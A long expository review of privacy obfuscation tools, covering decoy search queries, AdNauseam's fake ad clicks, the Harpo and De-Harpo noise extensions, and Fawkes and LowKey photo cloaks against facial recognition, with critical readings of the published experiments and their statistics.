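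Other attacks used smaller clues, such as capital letters. Houssiau and colleagues cite a 2009 attack of this kind by Chow and Golle, which presumably worked because TrackMeNot copied phrases from headlines while most people type in lower case. A designer can fix that quickly. Making decoys closer in meaning to the user's past searches is much harder, because the program would have to produce searches that this user might plausibly have made.

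*OB-PWS*, the 2012 paper by Balsa, Troncoso and Diaz, covered six designs, including TrackMeNot and GooPIR, and found weaknesses in all of them. For each, it described a way to filter out the decoys or undo the distortion of the profile. Balsa later called the flaws systematic. The paper's arguments were based on how the tools work, so we can't tell from them how many searches an attacker would recover in practice. But Houssiau and colleagues expect working versions of such designs to protect people less well than the designs would in theory.

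### A live test on Seznam.cz

None of these attacks shows what a search engine does with decoy queries. Most search engines don't reveal enough for an outsider to find out, but the Czech company Seznam shows logged-in users a list of their inferred "areas of interest" and updates it daily. Firc, Klusáček and Malinka (2025), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, used that list to observe how a real profiler responded to noise.

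They set up accounts for invented men with the same date of birth, each on its own virtual machine. Every account made 30 searches a day for ten days, in Czech, about sport, technology or travel, such as "letenky online" (flight tickets online). One account made only these searches, and a second did the same to show how much two identical users would differ by chance. A third also sent 90 decoys a day, each made of one to three random dictionary words in Czech, English, French or Spanish. Three quarters of its searches were fake, the same share as in the earlier travel example.

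The noisy account's list of interests moved well away from the ordinary account's list, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0001). The top ten search results changed only modestly. In the later experiments, the search results did not change significantly, while the interests kept shifting. This is close to the best outcome for someone who wants to spoil the profile and keep good search results.

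Decoys in Czech alone changed the profile more than decoys in eight languages. Firc and colleagues think this is because Seznam's profiling concentrates on Czech content. If so, a Turkish decoy may never affect the profile. Seven decoys for every real search also changed the profile's interests more than one did. In the earlier attacks, by contrast, extra decoys had not reduced the share of real searches that the classifiers recovered.

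In the last experiment, an account ran normal searches for five days before it began sending decoys. Its interests also shifted, though the evidence is weaker (p = 0.04). If the result holds up, people can use decoys to change a profile that already exists.

Each condition had only one account, so a quirk of that account could be mistaken for an effect of the noise. The statistical tests also treat the daily readings as independent, although each day's list of interests surely depends a lot on the previous day's. As a result, the p-values overstate the strength of the evidence.

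Firc and colleagues compared lists partly by their overlap, meaning the number of interests on both lists divided by the number on either. A low overlap is good evidence that the decoys added false interests to a profile, but much weaker evidence that they hid the true ones. Suppose the ordinary account's list is sport, technology and travel, and the noisy account's list has the same three plus nine others. The overlap is only 3 ÷ 12, or 0.25, even though all three true interests are still on the noisy list. They might even be easy to spot. If Seznam sorted the 90 daily decoys evenly into thirty categories, sport, technology and travel would get thirteen searches each, while every other category would get three.

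### Google's advertisements

*Distortion Search* (Mivule and Hopkinson, 2025) reports an experiment, apparently from about 2017, in which a user tried to hide an interest in buying a Toyota. The user added irrelevant words, such as "shoes.com" and "Nairobi Kenya", to searches about Toyotas, and clicked on unrelated results and advertisements. Over seven days, 16 websites showed the user 293 Google advertisements. Only 14 (about 5 per cent) were about Toyotas, but 161 were about cars.

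Mivule and Hopkinson count this as a success because they set out to hide the make of car, not the general interest in cars. Some of the extra words were about Hondas, so the many car advertisements aren't surprising. But they don't report a comparison user who searched for Toyotas without the extra words, so we can't tell how many Toyota advertisements Google would have shown anyway.

Mivule and Hopkinson also tested whether four standard classifiers could tell decoys from real AOL searches without knowing anything about a particular user. On a mix of 390 TrackMeNot decoys and 1,002 real searches, the classifiers were right between 72 and 84 per cent of the time. Calling every search real would have scored 72 per cent, so two of the four had learned almost nothing. Scores on Mivule and Hopkinson's own noisy searches were lower, between 52 and 78 per cent, which they read as a sign of better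 protection. However, that mix had a smaller share of real searches, and calling everything real would have scored only 67 per cent. Compared with that baseline, their method did about as well as TrackMeNot. The classifiers' poor scores also fit what Peddinti and Saxena found when they trained on the wrong person's history, which was that the attacks work mainly because the search engine knows what the user usually looks for.

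### Whether the search engine bothers

The attacks and the Seznam test seem to disagree because they measure different things. Peddinti and Saxena and Petit and colleagues measured how well a search engine could tell decoys from real queries if it tried. Firc and colleagues assumed a search engine that does not try, and Seznam behaved much like one. Their decoys were strings of random dictionary words, and their program never clicked on a result. A trained classifier could probably detect such decoys more easily than TrackMeNot's. Since the decoys still changed the profile, Seznam can't have been removing all of them.

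Cost is unlikely to explain this. Petit and colleagues ran their attack on an ordinary desktop computer, and search engines already hold the histories it needs. More likely, too few people send decoys for filtering to be worthwhile. If so, a tool that became popular would give search engines a reason to start filtering. Firc and colleagues expect their results to apply to Google and Bing, with some variation, but leave the testing to future work.

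For now, fake searches seem a reasonable way to blur the interests that an advertising system infers, provided they are in the search engine's main language and outnumber real searches several to one. They are a poor defence against anyone with a reason to read one person's log, now or later, such as an investigator with a court order. Houssiau and colleagues argue that the published attacks undo TrackMeNot's protection for past searches as well as future ones. They overstate this, since the best attacks on TrackMeNot recover about half of the real searches. But a search engine that has kept its logs can run any new attack on old searches, and the user can't add better decoys to them afterwards.

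For the same reason, Houssiau and colleagues reject the defence that TrackMeNot is mainly a protest and need not protect anyone very well. According to its website, the extension would make users' searches significantly harder to combine into accurate profiles, and some users may have searched more freely because they believed this.

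## Fake page visits and ad clicks

Unlike search engines, which use what people type into them, advertising profilers can track people from site to site with cookies and browser fingerprints, so the noise tools aimed at them fake page visits and ad clicks. Outsiders have also found these profilers easier to test than search engines, because some companies let people look up their own interest segments and because advertisers' bids to show a person an ad are often visible in the browser.

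### How AdNauseam clicks

AdNauseam is built around uBlock Origin, a popular blocker that checks everything a page tries to load against public lists of advertising and tracking addresses. AdNauseam blocks the invisible trackers but lets the visible ads download so that it can read the addresses they link to. It then hides each ad and sends a request to its address in the background, with the same technical details as a real click. The advertising network should therefore record clicks on ads that the user never saw.

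Users can set the share of ads that the extension clicks, from none to all, with a slider. By default, the extension leaves ads alone on sites that have promised to respect Do Not Track. It also saves a copy of every ad it finds to a "vault", where users can see what advertisers think of them and an estimate of what the clicks have cost.

*Engineering Privacy and Protest*, Howe and Nissenbaum's 2017 account of AdNauseam's design, describes a safety measure that makes its clicks less effective. Because ads sometimes carry malware, AdNauseam rejects cookies from the pages it visits and doesn't run their code. But an advertising network can answer a click with a short script and count the click only once the script has run. A network that does this doesn't count AdNauseam's clicks. Howe and Nissenbaum had tried opening the ads in sealed, invisible tabs instead, but had not found a version that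 was safe and worked in every browser.

It is also unclear what the fake clicks hide, because someone who uses the default settings sees hardly any ads and so makes no genuine clicks that a network could profile. Howe and Nissenbaum accept this and put more weight on what they call social privacy, meaning that the fake clicks make the network's overall statistics less accurate and less valuable. To protect an individual user, the clicks would have to add false interests to her profile, and Howe and Nissenbaum did not test whether they do.

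Clicking on every ad could confirm a person's real interests as well as adding false ones. AdNauseam clicks only on ads that a network has chosen to show, and the network chooses many of them from the profile it already holds. If it has labelled someone "travel-europe", it will show her hotels and flights, and AdNauseam will click on those. AdNauseam can also reveal more than a plain blocker. When Howe and Nissenbaum counted the outside companies that a browser contacted during a series of page visits, the browser contacted fewer with AdNauseam than with no blocker or the popular AdBlock Plus, but more than with uBlock Origin, because AdNauseam has to fetch the ads.

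### The Chrome ban

In the six months after AdNauseam's full release, its developers distributed more than 50,000 copies, most of them through Google's Chrome store. In January 2017, Google removed the extension from the store without warning. Google also stopped people from installing or updating it by hand, which locked existing users out of their saved ads.

When asked why it had banned the extension, Google cited a rule that an extension must have a single purpose that is clear to users. In a later email, it added that one extension should not both block and hide ads. Howe and Nissenbaum reply that most blockers do both, including uBlock Origin and AdBlock Plus, which Google had not banned. They suggest that Google objected to the tool because it works against Google's main business. Google's stated reason is doubtful, but nobody outside the company has shown what its actual reason was.

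AdNauseam is still available for Firefox, and its page in Mozilla's store (Howe, *AdNauseam*) listed 72,825 users after an update in July 2026. Users of Chrome and related browsers have had to install it by hand. According to the October 2025 release notes, *github dhowe/AdNauseam v3.26.0*, they need to switch on the browser's developer mode and replace the old files themselves.

That route has probably closed for most Chrome users, because Google has been retiring Manifest V2, the older extension standard on which the original uBlock Origin depends. 9to5Google (2026) reported that Chrome 150, due at the end of June, would remove the main workaround and that version 151 would remove what was left. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), Microsoft's Edge had already begun disabling uBlock Origin, while Opera planned to support the older standard for as long as it reasonably could. AdNauseam shares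 uBlock Origin's code, so it should be affected in the same way unless its developers rewrite it for the new standard.

### Whether Google counts the clicks

In January 2021, the media scholar Lee McGuigan reported in *MIT Technology Review* on a test he had run with Nissenbaum. They used an advertiser's account with Google and a publisher's account for a test website. When AdNauseam clicked on Google's ads on the site, the advertiser's account was charged and the publisher's account earned money, eventually about $100. Google accepted clicks from browsers operated by people and from three of the four automated browsers. InsideHook's *How to Confuse Google's Ad Network and Reclaim Some Data Privacy* quotes McGuigan's conclusion that AdNauseam works "most of the time".

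Google disagreed. "We detect and filter the vast majority of this automated fake activity," its spokeswoman Leslie Pitterson said in a statement that Input reprinted. She said that a small experiment could not represent Google's methods for detecting invalid traffic, and that those methods covered extensions such as AdNauseam. Google's published rules are consistent with her answer. *Invalid clicks* includes automated clicking tools in its definition, and *About invalid traffic* states that advertisers won't pay for any invalid traffic Google detects before billing them.

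Both sides could be right. Most automated clicks presumably come from fraudsters who run them in bulk, and Google could catch nearly all of those while missing a few clicks from an ordinary person's browser with an ordinary history. The test was small, but it is better evidence about AdNauseam in 2021 because Google offered no figures for that extension.

McGuigan and Nissenbaum's test measured charges, not profiles, so it does not establish that AdNauseam makes profiling unreliable, which is what a blog post that cites it, *The ad blocker that fights back* (2025), concludes. Google can apply different filters to the same activity. In an earlier experiment, described in The Drum's *Google AdWords charges advertisers for bot clicks* (2015), researchers had bots watch two YouTube videos 150 times. YouTube's public counter registered an average of 25 views, while Google's advertising system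 charged the researchers for 91 ad views. Similarly, a click that Google bills for might never be added to the user's profile, and a click that it filters out of the bill might still be added.

### Preset pages

Mozilla released a simpler tool, TrackThis, in 2019. The user picks one of four characters, and Gizmodo's *Mozilla Has a New Tool for Tricking Advertisers* lists them as Hypebeast, Filthy Rich, Doomsday and Influencer. TrackThis then opens 100 tabs with pages that such a person might visit, so that the trackers on those pages record the visits. Techweez (2019) told its readers to expect strange ads afterwards, and noted that Mozilla was using the tool to promote the tracking protection in its Firefox browser.

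People don't normally open 100 tabs from a known list at once, so a profiler can easily discard all of them. Everyone who picks the same character also gets the same list, whatever their own interests are.

A better tool would check how the pages it visits change the profile. In 2018, Martin Degeling and Jan Nierhoff did this with BlueKai, an advertising profiler owned by the software company Oracle. They visited pages from a prepared list, looked at the segments BlueKai assigned, and used them to choose more pages. They planted false segments, but did not try to hide what they were doing or limit the number of fake visits.

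### How Harpo picks a page

*HARPO* (Zhang, Psounis and colleagues, 2021) took the idea of feedback much further. It describes Harpo, an experimental browser extension that makes fake page visits in a hidden tab while the user browses. Harpo produces crafted noise, choosing each page for its expected effect on the profiler's model.

Harpo first uses a standard program called doc2vec to turn the text of every page the user visits into a vector, a list of 300 numbers. Pages with similar content get similar numbers, so Harpo can compare a page about dog food with one about cat litter without a list of topics.

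Next it has to predict how the profiler would react to a given set of pages. Oracle let people see their own segments in an online registry, but new segments took about two days to appear, so a program that waited for them after each attempt would take months to learn anything. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained surrogate models to imitate Oracle. They created 10,000 artificial users, had each visit 20 pages, waited two days and recorded the segments. This gave them 184 segments, of which 121 were common enough to use. They trained one model per segment to predict from the last 20 pages visited whether Oracle would assign it.

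They kept the 20 most accurate of these models. On average, the 20 predicted 96.57 per cent of the segments that Oracle assigned, and wrongly predicted a segment in 3.92 per cent of the cases where Oracle did not assign one. Other surrogate models predicted whether an advertiser would bid high or low. They were less accurate, at 73.43 and 18.28 per cent on the same two measures, probably because a bid also depends on who else is in the auction.

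Harpo chooses pages using a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest reward. Before each fake visit, the agent uses the vectors of the last 20 pages and a running memory of earlier ones to pick one of 193 product categories. Harpo then opens one of ten shopping pages in that category at random. The agent's reward is the amount by which the page increases the surrogates' error about the user. Because the agent learns to maximise the total reward over many steps, it can choose a page that does little by itself but makes a later one more effective. Zhang and colleagues can also subtract a penalty for revisiting a page, because repeat visits would make the noise easier to spot.

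The user decides how much noise to add, and Harpo works out the rate:

fake pages per hour = real pages per hour × noise share ÷ (1 − noise share)

At a noise share of 10 per cent, someone who opens 18 real pages an hour also gets two fake ones. Harpo loads each fake page in full and runs its scripts, so it avoids AdNauseam's problem of clicks that never register.

### What the noise did to Oracle's profiles

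Zhang and colleagues mainly score Harpo by the share of false segments:

share of false segments = segments that appear only with noise ÷ all segments in the noisy profile

They also count the changed segments, meaning those the noise added or removed. Suppose Oracle would normally give a user five segments, and with noise it drops one and adds four. Her profile now has eight segments, half of them false, and five have changed. If Oracle had instead kept all five and added five others, half of her segments would also be false. The share of false segments therefore doesn't show how many of the true ones remain. "True" here means only that Oracle assigned the segment without noise, and Oracle could have been wrong about her.

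In the live test, 100 artificial users visited 100 pages each. The first 20 pages were always real and 10 per cent of the rest were fake, an average of eight fake pages per user. Zhang and colleagues compared Harpo with adapted versions of the older tools and with two simpler ways of choosing from the same shopping pages.

| Source of fake pages | False segments | Changed segments | Average bid per 1,000 ad views |
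|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | $0.29 |
| AdNauseam (adapted) | 12.85% | 1.53 | $0.35 |
| TrackThis (adapted) | 32.67% | 2.81 | $0.26 |
| Shopping pages at random | 33.10% | 3.18 | $0.49 |
| Shopping pages with the best average effect | 31.27% | 3.19 | $0.60 |
| Harpo | 43.24% | 5.22 | $1.82 |

Visiting eight pages is a small burden for a profile that is more than two-fifths false. Harpo also did slightly better against Oracle than against the surrogates it had trained on, so the noise transferred well. But randomly chosen shopping pages reached 33 per cent, so much of the effect came from the kind of page rather than the learning. The learning mattered far more for the bids, which rose to 6.28 times their normal level with Harpo and only 1.69 times with random shopping pages.

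In their comparison with AdNauseam, Zhang and colleagues drew at random from a list of 2,000 advertising addresses to keep the noise share equal. The real extension clicks on the ads its user is shown, and by default on all of them. The 12.85 per cent comes from the random draws, so we can't tell whether the real AdNauseam would do better or worse.

The most important result for privacy is that, on average, only 1.33 of the 5.22 changed segments were removals, while the other 3.89 were additions. If 3.89 false segments made up 43.24 per cent of the profile, it had about nine segments, of which about five were true. Without noise, it would have had about 6.4 true segments. These figures are rough because they combine averages, but they suggest that Oracle still held nearly four-fifths of what it would otherwise have known.

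This is more useful for making a whole profile unreliable than for hiding a single fact. One of Oracle's segments was "health-dementia". Someone who had been reading about dementia and wanted to hide it would probably have kept that label, and advertisers who paid to reach people with it would still have reached her. She would have gained some deniability, because about four of the nine labels in her profile were false and an outsider could not tell which. Fake searches may have had a similar effect in the Seznam test.

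The higher bids are harder to interpret as a gain in privacy. Zhang and colleagues reason that a bid reflects how confident an advertiser is that the user will want the product, so a high bid for an irrelevant ad means the advertiser has misjudged her. They raised bids rather than lowering them because most bids are low and have more room to rise. But advertisers would look for visits to shopping pages as a sign that someone is about to buy, and a false belief that a user wants a new sofa doesn't remove a true belief about her health. The bids show that Harpo can mislead advertisers, who may then overpay, but they show little about what it conceals.

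No single version of Harpo produced all the best figures. Zhang and colleagues trained separate agents for segments and for bids. When they tested the agents trained on segments against the bidders, bids only doubled. The agent trained on bids changed 2.97 segments instead of 5.22.

Some of the changes may also be due to chance. Unlike Firc and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues do not report a comparison of two identical users without noise. The adapted AdNauseam changed only about 1.5 segments in total, so chance probably explains no more than that. But even 1.5 is more than the 1.33 removals, so the noise may have removed even fewer true segments than it seems.

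### Users who don't exist

A simple statistical model generated the 100 users in the live test. Each user had three favourite categories of website and a fourth group for everything else, and moved between them with probabilities taken from the 2006 AOL logs. Every page came from a list of 1,600 popular ones. Real people are less regular, and many of the pages that reveal most about them are not popular.

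Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with the browsing histories of 100 real AOL users. Harpo did about as well, with 45.06 per cent false segments and 5.14 changed segments. Bids rose from nine cents to $1.71, which is close to the earlier figure. That is almost 19 times the normal level, but mainly because the normal level was so low. The similar results are reassuring about the statistical model, although the histories were 15 years old, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people browse differently now.

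A bigger limitation is that every user started with a fresh browser, so Oracle had no earlier profile of them. Zhang and colleagues assume this throughout, and suggest that users could ask companies to delete their old data. Most people who install a noise tool have been online for years. Harpo has not been tested against a profiler that already has data on its users, as the search engine had in the attacks on TrackMeNot.

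Nobody can now check these results on the same profiler. VideoWeek (2024) reported that Oracle was winding down its advertising business, including BlueKai, after annual revenue had fallen to about $300 million. Oracle has since confirmed that the registry where people could see their segments is no longer available. Degeling and Nierhoff had tested an earlier version of the same profiler, so both experiments on advertising segments cover only one company, which has left the market. The remaining profilers may update their segments faster, use other data or clean it more carefully.

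### Spotting a Harpo user

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a profiler could detect Harpo. They assumed an adaptive profiler that sees every page a person visits, has a copy of Harpo and can collect unlimited examples. They trained a classifier on browsing histories with and without noise, then measured how often it misclassified new ones.

As the share of noise rose from 5 to 20 per cent, the profile became more distorted but the classifier made fewer detection errors, so a user has to give up some of one kind of protection to gain more of the other. For the same distortion, Harpo was harder to detect than the alternatives, partly because it varied its pages and tailored them to the user. The adapted versions of AdNauseam and TrackThis did worst. AdNauseam was easy to detect even though Zhang and colleagues had also put some advertising pages into the normal histories.

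The classifier only had to decide whether somebody was using Harpo. To recover the true profile, a profiler would have to pick out the fake pages, which the classifier did not try to do. Picking them out may be easier than one would expect from the test, because they all came from a pool of 1,930 shopping pages. A profiler with a copy of the tool could presumably list those pages and ignore every visit to them, unless the developers kept changing the pool.

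A profiler could also look for technical clues. Browsers let a page check whether its tab is in view, so that a video can pause when nobody is watching. Harpo's fake pages are always out of view, so a tracker could detect that the user never looks at them. Differences in loading time could also reveal the fake visits, and websites have several ways to detect which extensions a browser is running. Zhang and colleagues propose altering the browser so that it returns false results for such checks. Until somebody does that, a profiler may not need a classifier to detect the fake visits.

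Zhang and colleagues also tested whether noise can avoid changing particular labels, which could reduce the danger that a company will act on a false one. They marked five of the 20 segments as off limits and penalised the agent for changing them. In tests on the surrogates, the number of changes among those five fell from 0.71 to 0.12, while changes among the other 15 rose slightly, from 3.74 to 4.06. Crafted noise can therefore largely avoid particular labels without changing fewer of the others, at least where the surrogate predicts the labels well. Random noise can do this only by leaving out whole topics.

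### Noise that only the user can remove

Few people will miss well-targeted ads, but someone who fills her YouTube history with fake views will find her home page full of videos she doesn't want. In *A Utility-Preserving Obfuscation Approach for YouTube Recommendations* (2022), Zhang, Askari and colleagues tried to solve this with De-Harpo, a version of Harpo that adds fake views and then repairs the recommendations on the user's own computer.

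YouTube doesn't publish its profiles, so Zhang and colleagues inferred them from what it recommends. They sorted videos into 154 topics and compared the mix of topics that YouTube recommended with and without noise. Their measure of the distance between two mixes is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

distance = sum over all topics of (noisy share × log(noisy share ÷ clean share))

Suppose YouTube would normally recommend 80 per cent cooking and 20 per cent football to a user, but recommends 50 per cent of each when noise is added. The distance is 0.5 × log(0.5 ÷ 0.8) + 0.5 × log(0.5 ÷ 0.2), or about 0.22. Zhang and colleagues convert this distance to a percentage. Zero is the small distance that arises without noise because YouTube's recommendations vary between visits, and 100 per cent is the average distance between two randomly chosen users. If those two distances were 0.02 and 0.30, the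 user's score would be (0.22 − 0.02) ÷ (0.30 − 0.02), or roughly 70 per cent.

The evaluation of De-Harpo used 10,000 artificial users, 10,000 more based on people's activity on Reddit, and 936 real YouTube users. According to its summary of results, the fake views degraded YouTube's recommendations by up to 87.23 per cent, and the local filter restored up to 90.40 per cent of the proper ones. The reported distance was 93 per cent for histories in which 70 per cent of the videos were fake. That proportion of fake videos is far more noise than Harpo used against Oracle, and the software has to play them all in a background tab.

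The filter can estimate the mix of topics that YouTube would have recommended without the fake views. YouTube can't do this because it can't distinguish the real views from the fake ones. In a history of 30 videos, for example, only the nine about cooking might be the user's own. The filter has the list of real views, the full history and the recommendations that YouTube made from it, and it learned to make its estimate from many examples of all three. The noisy recommendations help because they show how YouTube is currently responding to a known set of videos.

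Zhang and colleagues base the argument on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The filter's advantage over YouTube is the information that the real history adds about the clean recommendations once the full history and the noisy recommendations are known. This is above zero as long as YouTube can't work out which views are real, but it would disappear if a classifier could pick out the fake ones. The argument proves only that the user can do better than YouTube, which might still do well.

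They therefore also tested a YouTube that first looks for De-Harpo users and then tries to remove their fake views. They conclude that it would make tens or hundreds of millions of mistakes. Much of this comes from YouTube's size, since a detector that wrongly flags one person in a hundred will flag ten million in every billion. Whether such mistakes would deter YouTube depends on how it treated the people it flagged. Banning ten million innocent people would be absurd, but giving slightly less weight to some of their views might do very little harm.

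The 90.40 per cent refers to the mix of topics, not to particular videos. Once the filter has estimated that the cooking fan should see 80 per cent cooking, the extension fills her home page from a stock of videos that it has collected by searching YouTube for the names of topics. She gets popular cooking videos that anybody would find, rather than the ones YouTube predicts she in particular would like. For many people, that prediction is the point of a recommendation.

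De-Harpo also assumes that YouTube learns about the user only from what she watches there. But YouTube draws on her Google searches and other activity too, unless she signs out, changes her settings or uses a browser that prevents it. As with Harpo, her true interests stay in the data, and Zhang and colleagues accept that YouTube still learns what her real video views reveal. It also learns false interests, and can't easily tell them from the real ones or judge which matter most to her. Zhang and colleagues advise anyone who wants YouTube to learn nothing about her real interests not to use it.

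## Altered photographs against facial recognition

Tools for searches and page visits add false records to the real ones, whereas tools for photographs let the user alter the real record before anyone collects it. A user may want to post a holiday picture in which her friends will recognise her, but not want a company to copy it and later use it to identify her in security camera footage. One such company, Clearview AI, had already collected more than 3 billion online photographs when *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) presented the best-known tool of this kind.

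### How a system matches faces

A recognition system first finds the face in a picture, then crops and straightens it so that the eyes and mouth are in about the same place each time. A neural network called a feature extractor turns the result into a vector, a long list of numbers. Developers train the network on many labelled faces, so two pictures of the same person give vectors that are close together, while pictures of different people give vectors far apart.

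The profiler keeps a gallery of photographs of people it can name, often because the pictures came from their social media pages. When it gets a new photograph, called a probe, it computes its vector and looks for the closest vectors in the gallery. *LowKey* (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, 2021) points out that police departments often want a list of suspects rather than a single name, so a system may report the 50 closest matches instead of only the closest (the "top-1" match). It may also ignore any match that isn't close enough.

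To add a person to such a system, the profiler only has to store another vector, and the user tries to make that vector wrong.

### How a cloak works

Shan and colleagues call their alteration a cloak. It consists of changes to a photograph's pixels that are too small for people to notice but move the photograph's vector a long way. The program looks for the cloak δ (delta) that solves this problem:

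maximise distance(F(x), F(x + δ)), while the visible change from δ stays below ρ

Here x is the original photograph, F is the feature extractor and ρ (rho) is the largest visible change the user will accept. The program moves the vector as far as it can while keeping the visible change within ρ. It works in small steps, each time calculating whether slightly brightening or darkening a pixel would move the vector further.

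In practice, Fawkes picks another person who looks very different from the user and moves the vector of the user's photographs towards that person's. This makes the search faster and avoids extreme vectors that a profiler might notice. In one illustration, the vectors for photographs of Gwyneth Paltrow move towards those for photographs of Patrick Dempsey.

Suppose vectors had only two numbers. The cloak has moved all the user's gallery photographs from (0, 0) to (10, 0), and a stranger in the same gallery is at (3, 4). A street camera's photograph of the user is uncloaked, so it is at (0, 0), which is 10 units from her gallery photographs and 5 from the stranger's. The system identifies her as the stranger, or as nobody if it ignores matches more than 4 units away.

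The user doesn't have to do anything in front of the camera, since the false data is already in the gallery. The cloak works better when the gallery contains more people the system could confuse her with. In one of Shan and colleagues' tests, it protected the user 68 per cent of the time in a system with two people and more than 99 per cent in a system with more than six.

The user rarely has the profiler's feature extractor, so she computes the cloak on a substitute model, called a surrogate, and relies on the cloak also working against the profiler's. Shan and colleagues improved this transfer by first training the surrogate to ignore small pixel changes. A cloak that still moves this surrogate's vectors has to alter features that other models are likely to use. LowKey, the second well-known tool, attacks four surrogates at once. Its calculation also includes the cropping and straightening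 step and favors changes that still work after the picture is blurred.

### What the first tools claimed

Shan and colleagues reported that Fawkes protected users more than 95 per cent of the time, regardless of how the profiler trained its model. They also tested it on commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company Face++. They uploaded 50 cloaked photographs of one co-author, then asked each service to identify that person in 32 unaltered ones. Cloaks made with an ordinary surrogate model protected the co-author in every test picture on Microsoft's service, 34 per cent of them on Amazon's and none on Face++. Cloaks made with the improved surrogate protected the co-author in every test picture on all three services.

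They also found that the protection depended on cloaking nearly all of a user's gallery photographs. It fell below 39 per cent once more than 15 per cent of them were unaltered. To address this, they proposed a second account that appeared to belong to somebody else, with pictures altered to produce vectors like those of the user's real face. The system would then match her to the false account. This kept protection above 87 per cent until almost a third of her photographs were unaltered, but only if she knew which feature extractor the profiler used.

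Cherepanova and colleagues criticised these tests for using a gallery of only 50 images and for scoring only the closest match. A small gallery doesn't obviously favour Fawkes, because its cloaks rely on the service mistaking the person for someone else in the gallery. The larger problem is probably that results from one person's photographs are weak evidence of how well cloaking works for anyone else. For their own test, Cherepanova and colleagues used FaceScrub, a collection of photographs of 530 celebrities, and protected 100 of them. On Amazon's service they added a million pictures of other people. The table gives the share of new photographs that each service still recognised.

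| Service and scoring | No protection | Fawkes | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, closest match | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, 50 closest | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, closest match | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

Fawkes had some effect on the closest match but almost none on the list of 50, so an officer who looked through the list would nearly always find the right person. LowKey worked almost perfectly against both services as they were then. Each team's tests favoured its own tool, but Cherepanova and colleagues tested many more people and used Fawkes at its strongest setting. Fawkes's developers released a major update a few months later.

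### Training on the cloaks

Later in 2021, *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, by Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, argued that tests of this kind leave out what happens after the user alters her photographs and the profiler builds a model. In reality, the profiler keeps collecting pictures and can change its model at any time, including after it has studied the tool.

Researchers tried two strategies on FaceScrub. In each trial, one person cloaked the 70 per cent of their pictures that were in the gallery, and the system had to identify that person in the remaining 30 per cent. The researchers repeated this with 20 people and measured how often the system was wrong.

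In the first strategy, an adaptive profiler runs other people's photographs through the tool, which is free for anyone to use, to get matching pairs of altered and unaltered pictures. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did this for 265 of the celebrities, then trained an existing feature extractor to recognise the same person in both versions. Pictures of only 50 people were enough for the new version of Fawkes, and of 150 for LowKey.

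Before this training, the system misidentified users of the three tools (Fawkes v0.3, Fawkes v1.0 and LowKey) between 55 and 77 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for unprotected people. Afterwards, it misidentified them no more often than it did the average person. The training had not included pictures of the users in the test, so its effect on the system's ability to recognise altered photographs extended to new faces.

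A profiler can also look for altered pictures and discard them, keeping any unaltered ones. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a detector on 25 people's photographs and tested it on those of 20 others. It found 99.8 per cent of the altered pictures, and 99.8 per cent of the pictures it flagged were altered. A detector trained only on Fawkes was also 99.4 per cent accurate when tested on LowKey, but one trained on LowKey missed more than half of the Fawkes pictures.

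Using a secret random element for each user might stop the profiler from learning how a tool alters photographs. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues mention this possibility but call it an open problem, and it would not help against the second strategy they describe.

### Waiting for a better model

In the second strategy, the profiler doesn't need to know about cloaks. It waits for someone to publish a better recognition model, then runs that model on the photographs it has already collected.

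Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the tools against seven feature extractors, none trained with knowledge of them. Fawkes v0.3, the original release from July 2020, substantially raised the error rate of only one, its surrogate. Fawkes v1.0, from April 2021, fooled its new surrogate every time and worked fairly well against three other established models. It failed against MagFace, a newer recognition model, and against a version of OpenAI's general-purpose image model, CLIP, that the researchers had adapted to faces.

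LowKey did better, fooling every conventional model including MagFace, but it gave little protection against CLIP. The adapted CLIP misidentified 16 per cent of LowKey users' pictures, roughly twice its normal error rate, but a system that recognises someone in 84 per cent of new photographs will soon identify her.

The dates complicate the conclusion that cloaks wear out. MagFace came out a month before Fawkes v1.0, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey, so in these cases nobody would have had to wait for a newer model to defeat the cloaks. The results show that cloaks failed against unfamiliar kinds of model from the start. That is worse for users than gradual decline, but it doesn't show that cloaks become less effective over time.

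The evidence that this protection weakens over time comes from an experiment on pictures of ordinary objects. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues computed small pixel changes that always kept the right label out of the five best guesses of four leading models from 2015. With the same altered pictures, a model from December 2015 included the right label in its five best guesses 36 per cent of the time, and one from October 2020 included it 86 per cent of the time. Newer models generally did better, although two from 2019 scored only 61 per cent.

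Models that resist cloaks can be slightly less accurate on ordinary pictures, and a profiler might not accept that just to catch a few tool users. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran the most accurate model first and used the resistant one only when the first had low confidence. Fewer than 2 per cent of ordinary photographs went through both, and overall accuracy didn't fall. The burden of filtering may protect people who send fake searches, but it seems a weak defence for people who alter their photographs.

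### Why the user cannot catch up

Once a profiler has copied a photograph, the user can't replace the cloak on that copy. The profiler can try one model after another, and the cloak has to defeat all of them for as long as the picture still resembles the user, which may be a long time. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite research in which systems with photographs of people at 20 could reliably recognise them at 30.

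Putting a stronger Fawkes cloak on new photographs does little to protect users whose older photographs have a weaker one. When all of a user's pictures had the v1.0 cloak, the model was wrong every time, but when half had v0.3 instead, it was wrong only 6 per cent of the time. The system needs to find only one picture close to the user's real face, and the weakly protected half contained many. Fawkes had been downloaded 500,000 times by April 2021, and those early users could not regain their protection by updating.

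For the same reason, a single unaltered photograph greatly weakened the protection. Most adults already have such photographs online, and a profiler could build its gallery from those posted before the first cloaking tools appeared. Fawkes's second-account remedy would not affect such a gallery.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that there can be no arms race, because the profiler can apply each improvement to old pictures that users can no longer alter. They hope for legislation instead. By contrast, someone who wears a printed pattern in front of a camera can adapt to the profiler's model, because the profiler has chosen it first.

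The conclusion seems right for anyone who wants lasting protection from a company that keeps photographs. Shan and colleagues themselves had written that they were "under no illusion" that Fawkes was future-proof. The argument is weaker against more modest uses.

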